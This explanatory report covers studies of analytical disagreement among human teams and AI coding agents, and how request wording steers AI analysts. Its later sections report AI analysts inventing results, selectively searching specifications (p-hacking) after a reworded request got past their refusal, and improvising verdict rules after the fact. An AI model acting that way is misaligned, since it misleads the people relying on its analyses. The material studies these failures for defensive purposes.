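In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The results again varied widely, and the teams' characteristics did little to explain why. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a survey of reforms in science, cites the study as evidence that agreement between researchers can be low regardless of their methodological expertise.

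Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data included two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing, which makes at least 12 possible pairs. If immigration reduced support for unemployment benefits and left support for pensions unchanged, two teams could disagree and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

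Both points apply to business questions, which are often vague. Some of the disagreement this causes will disappear once the person asking says which two measures they meant.

### One hundred published studies

Many-analysts studies may overstate how much analysts disagree if organisers tend to pick questions that divide people. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by sampling 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as economics, psychology and political science. For one claim from each study, at least five people independently re-analysed the original data. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses.

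To compare such different studies, they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each group and one group averages 2 points more than the other, d is 0.2.

| Measure of agreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Re-analyses with an effect within 0.05 of the original d | 34% |
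| Re-analyses with an effect within 0.20 of the original d | 57% |
| Re-analyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Re-analyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Re-analyses that reached the opposite conclusion | 2% |
| Claims for which every re-analyst reached the original conclusion | 34% |

The two 34% figures measure different things and match by coincidence. The direction of a result was much more stable than its size and rarely reversed (about 11 in 504).

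If each re-analyst had been equally likely (74%) to confirm every claim, all five would have confirmed only about 22% of claims. They confirmed 34%, so some claims were more robust than others. A second analysis is therefore informative about the particular result, and a company can learn something from repeating even a few of its important analyses.

Three-quarters of the re-analysts' conclusions matched the originals, but *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, opens by describing them as "completely different from those of the original researchers". It correctly reports further down that most re-analyses confirmed the originals. Anyone who read only the opening would be misled, and the same could happen with the first sentence of an AI-written report.

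Re-analysts tended to find smaller effects, with an average d of 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. The original researchers may have favoured larger effects, or the re-analysts smaller ones. Results were no more robust with larger samples or with analysts who rated their own expertise higher.

The type of study seemed to matter. All the re-analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies. Experimenters usually have fewer variables to choose from and fewer differences between groups to correct for.

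These figures could be too high or too low. Aczel and colleagues dropped studies whose original result could not be reproduced, and the re-analysts could read the original paper, which may have nudged them towards its method. But researchers also like to find something new, which may have had the opposite effect.

### The garden of forking paths

A single analyst can also go wrong by making reasonable choices one at a time. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the "garden of forking paths", and Silberzahn and colleagues discuss their argument. An analyst might look at the data, notice a pattern and run one test on it. If the data had looked different, the analyst would have noticed and tested another pattern, so chance had many opportunities to produce something worth testing, even though running only one test seems honest.

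Suppose the fictional retailer runs a promotion in five regions and it has no effect. Each region still has a 5% chance of a random jump in sales large enough to pass the usual significance test. If the regions vary independently, the chance that at least one of them jumps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An analyst who sees a jump in the west and tests only the west will report a significant effect. An AI analyst that looks at one result before choosing the next query can easily do the same, and the finished report will show only the one test.

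Choosing the test before seeing the data prevents this. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that it would not have made their 29 teams agree, because each team would have chosen a different test in advance.

### The specification curve

A single analyst can also find out how much the choice of analysis path matters. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the specification curve, in which the analyst runs as many defensible analyses as possible and plots the results in order of size. Marks below the curve show which choices produced each result. The analyst can then work out how likely so many significant results would be if there were no real effect. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* groups this method with many-analysts studies and with older sensitivity analyses, which researchers in many fields use to report uncertainty.

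The retailer's quarter makes a small example, with its two measures and two comparisons. Suppose that sales after returns, now $1.02 million, were $1.18 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Sorted by size, the four paths look like this:

| Measure | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales after returns | Same quarter a year earlier | −13.6% |
| Orders placed | Same quarter a year earlier | −4.0% |
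| Sales after returns | Previous quarter | −1.9% |
| Orders placed | Previous quarter | +9.1% |

Only one of the four paths shows any growth, and "Sales grew strongly" describes that one. A manager who saw all four would at least ask why the report used it.

However, these paths answer different questions. The change since spring and the change since last year can both be right, so the spread mostly reflects how vague "How did sales do?" was. A specification curve measures uncertainty only if its paths are different reasonable ways to answer the same question, such as how much the promotion added to sales.

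The curve also depends on who draws up the list. An analyst who includes ten versions of orders placed and one of sales after returns will get a curve that seems to show agreement. Including the outdated football clubs would add results that deserve no weight. A crowd of analysts considers choices that one person might miss, but Schweinsberg and colleagues warn that a crowd can agree because everyone shares a false assumption.

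Crowds of human analysts are also slow. The football project took 20 months. AI analysts could make both methods much cheaper. Researchers have already reanalysed the football data with AI. They have also asked 150 AI agents whether trading volume had changed, the kind of question that 164 teams of finance researchers had worked on earlier.

### Which business questions are like these?

In these studies, researchers tested claims about how people behave, and many of those effects were small or disputed. Many dashboard figures, by contrast, have a definition that the finance department agreed years ago, so the studies do not show that a quarter of dashboard figures are wrong.

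| Manager's question | Where competent analysts could differ | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much did we invoice in September? | Hardly anywhere, if the definition is fixed | None of these studies |
| Did the checkout page that we showed to random customers get more orders? | Exclusions and the time window | Experiments in Aczel and colleagues |
| Did the promotion raise sales? Do we pay women less for the same work? | Controls, comparison group and model | Silberzahn and colleagues |
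| Are our best customers becoming less loyal? | All of those, plus the meaning of "best" and "loyal" | Schweinsberg and colleagues |

If two answers about September's invoices differ, somebody has made a mistake, and comparing the answers with the accounts should show who. An agreed definition doesn't guarantee a correct figure. AI agents that tried to reproduce official European statistics had definitions to follow and still gave many wrong answers with no sign of an error.

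No record shows how much the promotion really increased sales. It helps to choose the comparison before seeing the data, and then to try a few others. How much the differences between analyses matter depends on the decision. If reasonable analyses put the extra sales between 2% and 9%, they all show that the promotion helped, but if it needs 5% to cover its cost, they lead to different decisions about whether to repeat it. If sales had doubled, the choice of analysis would hardly have mattered.

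The manager needs to define "loyal" before anyone can answer the question about loyal customers. More analysis can show that the answer changes with the definition, but only someone who knows how the answer will be used can choose one.

One sentence can mix these types. If a report says "Orders rose 9% thanks to the summer promotion", anyone at the retailer could check the 9% against the order records, but 29 careful teams might well disagree about whether the promotion caused the rise.

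## 150 AI agents asked whether trading volume had changed

In 2021, 164 teams of finance researchers answered the same six questions about the same trades. For *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave them 720 million trade records covering 17 years of EuroStoxx 50 futures, which are contracts tied to an index of large euro-area companies. Each question asked whether a feature of this market had changed over time. The teams chose their own measures and estimated the average yearly change.

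Researchers normally report a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if they had drawn a different sample. Menkveld and colleagues studied how much it varies when different researchers analyse the same sample, and called this the nonstandard error. They measure it by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of a set of estimates. That range ignores extremes, which was useful because one team reported a change of 74,491% a year.

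One question was about market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk, in which past movements don't help predict the next one. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, with an interquartile range of 6.7 percentage points. The median team's standard error was 2.5 points, so in a bell-shaped distribution sampling error alone would give an interquartile range of about 1.35 × 2.5 = 3.4 points. The teams' choices produced a spread about twice as wide. Most teams underestimated how much they would disagree, even though some stood to win $300 for a good guess.

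The project took about 27 years of academic labour, which is why few people had tried anything like it. AI agents greatly reduce the labour such a project needs.

### The same design with AI agents

Gao and Xiao's *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hundred ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the more expensive Opus 4.6. Every agent received the same six questions, which overlapped only partly with those of the human teams, and the same 66 gigabytes of data. The data contained more than seven billion trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares.

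Each agent then worked alone to pick its measures, write and run the code, and deliver a report of 2,000 to 4,000 words. This typically took 53 minutes and cost about $3. The whole experiment, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558.

Gao and Xiao ran each agent in a sealed environment because agents in a trial without one had read each other's reports. A company that runs several agents on one question should do the same, since agents that share a folder may not give independent answers.

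### Dollars or shares

The volume question was, in full, "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents added up the dollar value of the trades and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted the shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. The interquartile range across all 150 was 10.69 points, which is the distance between the two groups. The range was much smaller among agents that chose the same measure, at 0.25 points for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

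Both answers can be true. Suppose a fund's price rises by 12% while the number of shares traded falls by 5%:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one share | $10.00 | $11.20 | +12% |
| Shares traded | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |
| Dollar volume | $10,000 | $10,640 | +6.4% |

Dollar volume is the number of shares traded times their average price, so the changes multiply: 1.12 × 0.95 = 1.064. Dividing the agents' estimate for dollar volume by their estimate for share volume (1.061 ÷ 0.954) gives a price rise of about 11% a year. SPY's price did rise steeply over the decade.

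Whether a reader needs dollar volume or share volume depends on what the number is for. Someone who wants to know how much money passes through the fund needs dollars. A broker that earns a fixed fee per share needs shares, and its business was shrinking. Similarly, when a retailer raises prices by 12% and sells 5% fewer items, its finance director sees revenue grow while its warehouse manager has fewer items to pack.

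Taking the median of the agents' estimates doesn't resolve their disagreement. The median of all 150 was growth of 5.84%, but only because more agents measured volume in dollars than in shares. If 16 of the 90 agents that chose dollars had chosen shares, the median would have been a fall of more than 4%. The median also depends on the mix of models. Opus agents chose dollars 40 times out of 50, while the 100 Sonnet agents split evenly, so the median for the Sonnet agents alone would have been somewhere between the dollar and share estimates, probably at a figure that no agent reported.

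### When the instructions supplied the definition

Another question concerned the quoted spread, which is a cost of trading. The instructions defined it as the best ask (the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell) minus the best bid (the highest price anyone offers to pay). All 150 agents found that the spread had fallen, by a median of 6.21% a year. The interquartile range was 0.43 percentage points, against 10.69 for volume. Most of this variation in the spread estimates came from whether an agent fitted a straight line to the spread or to its logarithm. Fitting a line to the logarithm assumes a constant percentage change.

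Gao and Xiao also compared this estimate with the raw data, in which the average spread fell from about 0.49 hundredths of a percent of the price in 2015 to 0.28 hundredths in 2024, or roughly 6% a year. This comparison is better evidence than the agreement among agents because it doesn't depend on how many of them made the same choice.

The instructions also described the realized spread, a trader's gross profit measured by comparing the price of a trade with the market price some time later, but did not say how to average it over millions of trades. Some agents counted every trade equally and others gave large trades more weight, and the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was 5.28 points.

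The agents were told only that volatility "captures the magnitude of price fluctuations within a trading day", which is not much more precise than the wording for volume. They still gave similar estimates, with an interquartile range of 0.54 percentage points around a rise of 3.08% a year. Gao and Xiao count this question as well specified, but the agents may just have tended to measure volatility the same way.

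### The habits of different models

The two models usually chose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows whether one price movement helps to predict the next. All 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price swings over longer and shorter periods. For the quoted spread, 90% of Sonnet agents fitted their line to the raw values, while 86% of Opus agents fitted it to the logarithms. A person who uses only one of these models would usually see the same method and might not learn about the other.

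Small decisions within a method can also reverse the answer. A variance ratio of 1 means that prices follow a random walk, so a market whose ratio moves from 0.90 to 0.95 has become more efficient. Its signed deviation from 1 has risen from −0.10 to −0.05, but its absolute deviation has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. The same choice arises with autocorrelation, where agents that used absolute values found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

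Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, later gave the same task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents. For the quoted spread, the median was again a fall of 6.2% a year. For volume, 34 of the 35 agents counted shares, and the interquartile range shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. The one agent that counted dollars found growth of 5.8%, close to the figure from the Claude agents that had also counted dollars.

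A company that put this question to Codex 35 times would probably have heard almost every time that volume had fallen, while one that asked Opus 50 times about the same data would have heard from 80% of its agents that volume had grown. Repeating a question to one model mostly shows how consistently that model picks a measure, and gives little evidence of whether the measure suits the person asking. Brown's database test has a related weakness, since it counted an answer as correct when two of three AI models shared it.

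Models can disagree before any statistical analysis begins. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how models turn the text of 1,946 company earnings calls into numbers, and treats their disagreement as a property of the measurement procedure.

### Review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tested two remedies that people use. In the first revision, each agent received written comments and scores from two AI reviewers. In the next, it received the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest. This is the interquartile range for each question, in percentage points a year:

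| Question | Before feedback | After written reviews | After seeing five top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The written reviews barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates, even though 42% of agents changed a measure in response and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point. On the vaguer questions, agents moved towards the median about as often as away from it. By contrast, the spread of the human teams' estimates shrank by 47% over three rounds of feedback.

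For trading volume, the reviewers gave higher scores to reports that measured it in dollars, the more common choice. Picking the best-rated of several AI reports may therefore just mean picking the most popular method.

The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Where estimates converged among agents using the same measure, their range narrowed by 80% to 99%. This figure excludes market efficiency and volatility, where the range grew. On efficiency, two of the five reports used the signed version of the variance ratio. Some agents copied it and found a rise of about 5.5% a year, while others used absolute values and found almost no change.

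The volume results are the best evidence that the agents were imitating. Two of the top five reports used dollars, two used shares and one counted the number of trades. Afterwards, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. Results within each group became almost identical, with ranges of 0.007 points for dollars and 0.001 for shares, but the gap between the groups didn't close at all.

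This pattern seems odder than the near-random shuffle Gao and Xiao call it. An agent that copied one of the five reports at random would have kept its own measure 40% of the time, but only 9% of agents did. They seem to have treated the reports as a reason to change, whatever they had done before. Gao and Xiao infer "imitation without understanding" from who switched to what, not from the reasons the agents gave, so other explanations remain possible. But it's hard to think of a good analytical reason for the two groups to switch in opposite directions.

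The 150 agents' close initial agreement on the volatility trend was weak evidence that their estimate was reliable. At first, only 1% of them made a separate allowance for 2020 and 2022, and the estimated trend was about 3.1% a year. After seeing the top reports, 96% made the allowance, and the estimate dropped to about 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether the agent used raw values or logarithms. Setting those two years aside is defensible but debatable, because it depends on whether the reader cares about the underlying trend or about everything that happened.

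### AI agents against the 164 teams

The two experiments used different data and mostly different questions, so comparing them can't show whether AI agents disagree less than people do. *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) made a direct comparison by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the original six questions and instructions 158 times. The futures data are confidential, so the model saw only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers.

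The AI agents' estimates mostly varied less than those of the human teams. Their interquartile range was 4.2 points on market efficiency, compared with 6.7 for the human teams, and 0.1 compared with 1.2 on the share of trading done for clients. The AI interquartile range was wider on two of the six questions. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was narrower for the AI agents on five of the six.

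The AI results were tightly clustered because the runs used similar methods. On the two questions for which Huang and colleagues detail the choices, all 158 AI runs fitted the same kind of trend line, compared with about 35% of human teams. Most human teams averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. No AI run removed or capped outliers, while about a third of the human teams did. Gao and Xiao's agents could see their data, and 85% of them did nothing about outliers either, so this may not be because Huang and colleagues' model never saw the data.

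On the more complex questions, the AI medians also diverged from the human ones. Huang and colleagues describe the result as "precision without alignment". They use "AI error" to mean a departure from what the human teams did, and they acknowledge that the humans are sometimes wrong. Many human teams averaged daily percentage changes and scaled the result up to a year, which can badly distort a trend and produced some huge apparent declines. No AI run averaged relative changes, which explains part of why the AI estimates clustered more tightly.

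When asked about clients' share of trading, the AI runs split almost evenly between measuring volume in euros and in contracts, yet their answers were nearly identical. Clients and other traders deal at much the same price on any one day, so dividing client volume by total volume cancels out the price. The price doesn't cancel out of total volume itself, which is why the choice between dollars and shares mattered so much for SPY.

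Gao and Xiao suggest that disagreement among AI agents is a lower limit on disagreement among people, because any choice that divides the agents would also divide human researchers. But the agents disagreed more than the humans on the share of client orders that were market orders (orders to trade at once at the going price), with a range of 4.1 points against 0.8. A tenth of the AI runs reported that this share grew by at least 120% a year. That is impossible over 17 years, since at that rate even a share that started at 1% would pass 100% within six.

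Those runs probably contained coding faults. When Huang and colleagues applied each run's main choices in a common program, the AI range on this question fell to zero. One possible cause is that the field identifying which side started a trade exists for only part of the period. Code that read the blanks as "no" would show a sudden, enormous rise. Someone who checked whether the figure was possible would have caught the error, whatever its cause.

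### The same prompt, ten times

The agents analyzing SPY could inspect their data, and the question about volume was vague. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested a more routine task, closer to what a company might give a junior analyst. The model had to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointed people, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, relate that rate to the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

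Cui and Alexander tested six models from three companies, with two ways of giving the instructions and four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. The models could not see the results of their code or revise it, so an agent that checks its own output might do better.

Nearly all the output files had the right columns and plausible values. But runs with identical settings gave different results, even at a temperature of zero, where one might expect identical results. The estimates fell into clusters, much as they had for volume. Here the clusters came from data preparation, because runs differed in how they sorted records, which determined whose appointment counted as the first, and in whether they kept records with no department. Those choices changed the rates and everything calculated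 from them.

The differences between runs affected the numbers more than the conclusion. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, as the human analysis had, although the estimated slope was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A few runs that received all the instructions at once produced results that could have led to the opposite conclusion. A company that ran the job only once would not have known whether its result was one of these.

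### Define the measure first

These experiments suggest that anyone who asks an AI system for a number should write down the measure first, which takes little effort. For SPY, asking "Did the dollar value of daily trades change between 2015 and 2024?" would have removed nearly all the disagreement. The retailer's manager could ask whether the number of items sold, after returns, was higher than in the same quarter a year earlier. A request for an average should also state whether a large order counts for more than a small one. A company with a semantic layer can store these decisions there, so nobody has to repeat them in every request.

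Managers often don't know which measure they need until they see the alternatives, so the AI analyst should list the reasonable ones and calculate each. A dashboard tile reading "Trading volume: +6.1% in dollars, −4.6% in shares" takes one extra line and gives the reader more information than 150 reports with one figure each. The choice of measure may not matter if they all move in the same direction, but otherwise the manager has to decide what the number will be used for.

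Most of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents had only rediscovered the same few analytical choices, so their later paper automated a fuller search. One agent lists the possible choices for a published study, another judges which are defensible before any results exist, and a third runs the combinations. The median cost for ten published studies was $56 per study. In most of the studies, most combinations gave a result in the same direction as the published one, but it was often no longer statistically significant. An OpenAI model that repeated the whole process reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten. When one model's list omitted a decisive choice that the other's included, the published result looked more robust than it should have, so it is safer to use lists from two companies' models than from one.

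Even after the measure is defined, five repeated runs at about $3 each would show whether the definition left anything open. Cui and Alexander advise using models from at least two providers. If the results differ, a good first check is to compare the number of records each run kept. The definition must be settled before anyone sees the results, because someone who has already seen +6.1% and −4.6% could define "volume" to get either one.

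## What happens when the request hints at the wanted answer

The wording of a request can steer an analysis before any results exist. A manager who has just run an expensive marketing campaign may well type "show that the campaign worked". A human analyst might object or go along with it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested what AI analysts do by giving them the same data and hypotheses with five different wordings of the request, in 4,946 runs.

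### Three hypotheses and five wordings

One of the three datasets was the football data that the 29 human teams had analysed. Another came from an experiment on programmers, with the hypothesis that they take longer on a task when they have AI assistance. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology.

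Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, which rules out disagreements like the one between dollars and shares. For football, the quantity was the adjusted difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players in the chance of a red card. The AI analysts still chose which records to exclude, which factors to control for and which statistical model to use. On the television question, those choices were enough to produce both positive and negative estimates.

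The analysts ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each analyst worked alone for up to an hour, then wrote a report and judged whether the data supported the hypothesis.

| Wording | What the analyst was told |
|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false, and any evidence for it may be noise |
| Neutral | To do a rigorous analysis, with no view on the hypothesis |
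| Favourable | To assume that the hypothesis is true, and that a paper for a top journal depends on the result |
| Confirmation-seeking | To search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, without mentioning it in the report |

The favourable wording still required sound methods. The two confirmation-seeking wordings went far beyond a hint, instructing the analyst to try many models, subgroups and data transformations and to present the most supportive defensible result as the main one. They also described the exercise as a stress test and forbade inventing data, although the strongest version ended with "I DONT CARE HOW".

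### An auditor that reads the whole run

In pilot runs, some analysts wrote confident reports whose results were entirely invented. Others repeated the published football findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Nobody could have detected either fault from the report alone, because an invented table looks the same as a real one.

Bertran and colleagues had a second AI system audit every run. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to act as a critical journal reviewer, read the full transcript, including the code and its output, so it could check whether the numbers in the report came from a calculation. It scored each run from 0 to 10 on 13 criteria, including whether the analyst had estimated the requested quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the size and uncertainty of the result. The auditor was supposed to give zero on all 13 to any report whose results it could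 not find in the transcript.

Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The share that failed depended heavily on the wording:

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
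| All four | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

Nearly a quarter of the runs failed even with the neutral wording. Across all wordings, failed runs were much more likely to contain a search for a favourable specification, an overstated conclusion or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited its own runs, so its low failure rates under the first three wordings are somewhat suspect. But bias towards its own work is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it was also the stronger of the two Claude models and the auditor rejected nearly half of its runs under the strongest wording. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that how best to evaluate AI auditors is an open question.

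The auditor also failed to catch some elementary errors consistently. In just under 1% of runs, the analyst reported that the data supported the hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. A few lines of ordinary code caught these errors consistently by comparing the sign of the estimate with the predicted direction.

### Mild hints moved little, and requests for support moved a lot

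The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the programming question when the wording changed from sceptical to strongly confirmation-seeking. Most of that increase came from the confirmation-seeking wordings. The sceptical and favourable wordings produced only modestly different results, which resembles the weak link between human team leaders' beliefs and their estimates in the football study.

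Removing the runs that failed the audit hardly changed the support rates under the first three wordings. It lowered the rates under the last two, most of all on the programming question, but those rates were still higher than under the first three.

This is roughly what one should expect from an auditor that judges runs one at a time, because an analysis can follow accepted practice at every step and still be the most favourable of many that the analyst might have reported. A manager can also select a favourable report when the request is worded neutrally. Suppose a neutral request produces support for a false claim in 20% of runs. If the manager runs it five times, the chance of at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The manager could keep that report, and it could pass the audit because its transcript contains no record of the other four runs.

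The 66-point gap is probably much larger than an ordinary business request would cause, because managers don't normally write a page of instructions on how to make a dataset support a conclusion. The models tested are also more than a year old.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested newer agents with shorter prompts. They asked Claude Code (on Opus 4.7) and Codex (on GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces support for social policies, a question that 73 human teams had worked on. Each agent did 20 runs per wording. Stating a belief in the hypothesis in the prompt had little effect. Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in five of 20 runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three. Chance could easily explain these differences, and the average estimates barely moved.

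When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis", the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%.

Claude Code's estimates were much the same as before, so the change came from how it drew conclusions from them. Under the neutral wording, half of its conclusions quoted a rule the run had set in advance, such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the new wording, only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule. One run made up a rule after the fact and declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the hypothesized direction.

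The comparison of estimates covers every model that an agent fitted, so it could miss a change in which models the agent put first. Still, managers who read only the verdict are the most exposed to this fault, and looking at the underlying numbers gives some protection.

### The request that got past the refusal

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Samuel Asher, Janet Malzahn and colleagues tested whether two coding agents would do it in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026). Balani and Panda describe the design in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026). The agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found no effect or almost none. Asher and colleagues used two framings of the research and four levels of pressure for a significant result.

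Both agents gave stable estimates when the request was neutral. When Asher and colleagues openly asked for significant results, the agents refused to manufacture them, saying this would be scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When asked instead to show the limits of uncertainty, the agents complied, searching systematically through different specifications and reporting inflated effects. The inflation was larger in studies whose design left the analyst more choices.

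The last request sounds more responsible than the one the agents refused. Reporting a range of defensible estimates is good practice, as specification curves do, but taking only the top of the range is a problem. A manager who asks in good faith for "the most optimistic figure we could defend" is making much the same request and has no reason to expect a refusal.

In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summary statistics from an invented study and asked for a report, in wording that ranged from neutral to an instruction to search deeply for any positive signal. Only five of the 480 reports made a result look better than it was. The model could not run new analyses to look for a better result. Together with the Asher results, this suggests that pressure does most harm when the agent has the raw data and can choose how to analyze it.

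Pressure in the other direction did more damage in that experiment. When the AI was told to be as critical as possible, 29 of 30 reports on a real, consistent effect cast unwarranted doubt on it. Asking an AI analyst to criticise a favourable report is therefore a poor way to find out whether the report is right, because the analyst will probably find something to object to either way.

An average score can also hide the effect of pressure towards a particular answer, because an agent that leans towards confirming findings is right whenever the findings do reproduce. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents that were nudged towards confirming published findings did no worse overall than without the nudge. Claude Code scored 94.1% with it and 93.4% without. But on the findings that do not reproduce, the nudged agents scored only 70% (Claude Code) and 60% (Codex).

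A request can produce false findings without favouring any particular answer. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, compared with the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance. Both models date from the second half of 2026, so improvements in models have not removed the problem. Some agents corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because their choice of analyses already depended on the data.

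### "Show that the campaign worked"

Suppose the fictional retailer emails a discount code to 10,000 randomly chosen customers on 1 September and holds back another 10,000 for comparison. Each group placed orders worth $175,000 in August. In September the emailed customers place orders worth $210,000, and the others place orders worth $200,000. The emailed customers later return goods worth $28,000, and the others return $16,000.

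| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders per person, customers who opened the email against those who did not | $30 against $15 (+100%) |
| Emailed customers' orders, September against August | +20% |
| September orders, emailed customers against held-back customers | +5% |
| September orders after returns, emailed customers against held-back customers | −1.1% |

An AI analyst asked to "show that the campaign worked" could cite either of the first two rows and report only correct numbers, but both are poor evidence. Customers who open a shop's emails are likely to be keener customers anyway, and the held-back customers' orders rose 14% with no email. The third row is a fair comparison, and it would be the right one if the retailer only wanted more orders. The fourth shows that returns offset the gain. A difference of $2,000 on sales of $184,000 could easily be chance, so the campaign made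 no clear difference to sales after returns.

A better request would name the measure, the period and the comparison group:

"For orders placed from 1 to 30 September, compare sales after returns between the customers we emailed and the customers we held back. Count returns up to 31 October. Give the difference and its 95% interval. We will repeat the campaign if the difference is at least $8,000."

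The final sentence sets the rule for the verdict. Claude Code improvised that rule when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it for support. The manager should base the threshold on the campaign's costs and choose it before seeing any results.

Turning the order into a question, "Did the campaign work?", would be a smaller improvement and would still leave all four rows of the table open. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that chatbots showed almost no sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) when people asked questions. Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when people stated the same claim. Having the model rewrite a statement as a question worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. The study covered advice on subjects such as hobbies and health, with no data to analyse, so the 24-point difference will not carry over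 to a sales report.

A request has to name the measure and also leave out the wanted answer. Bertran and colleagues fixed the measure in every run, and confirmation-seeking wordings still moved the verdicts by tens of points.

Some direct evidence suggests that a detailed request helps. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one of the 29 teams in the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own. The test used only one method, though, and a vaguer one might have let the estimates vary more. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that specifying everything in advance avoids the problem but makes an agent much less useful, since an agent that may run only one calculation will never notice the returns. A workable compromise is to have the agent answer the defined question first, then explore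 freely and label anything else it finds as a lead to test on new data.

### Disclosing the prompt

Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who presents an AI-made analysis should disclose the exact prompts, just as researchers share code and data, and should also present a range of defensible results. On a dashboard, a link beside each chart to the prompt that produced it could be enough for disclosure.

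The case for disclosing the prompt is strong because the other materials may contain no errors. Anyone who checked the code behind the 20% rise would find that it adds up September and August correctly. Only the request, "show that the campaign worked", explains why the AI analyst compared those two months. The prompt should come from the system's own log, since the analyst can leave it out of the report. The most strongly worded prompt in the experiment included an instruction to do so.

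Disclosing the final prompt is less useful when it was one of many. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn that a researcher can adjust a prompt until the desired result appears, and that the published version may still look neutral. They propose committing to the analysis before the model that will run it is released, so that nobody can tune the prompt on that model. Few managers can wait for a new model, but a company can log every prompt and run and publish how many there were. This would also show when a manager had run a neutral request five times and kept one report.

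The agent may also take hints from material outside the prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues count codebooks and project instructions as part of what an agent receives. A folder of slides titled "Campaign success story" could bias an analysis even when the prompt is neutral, and so could an earlier message in the same conversation.

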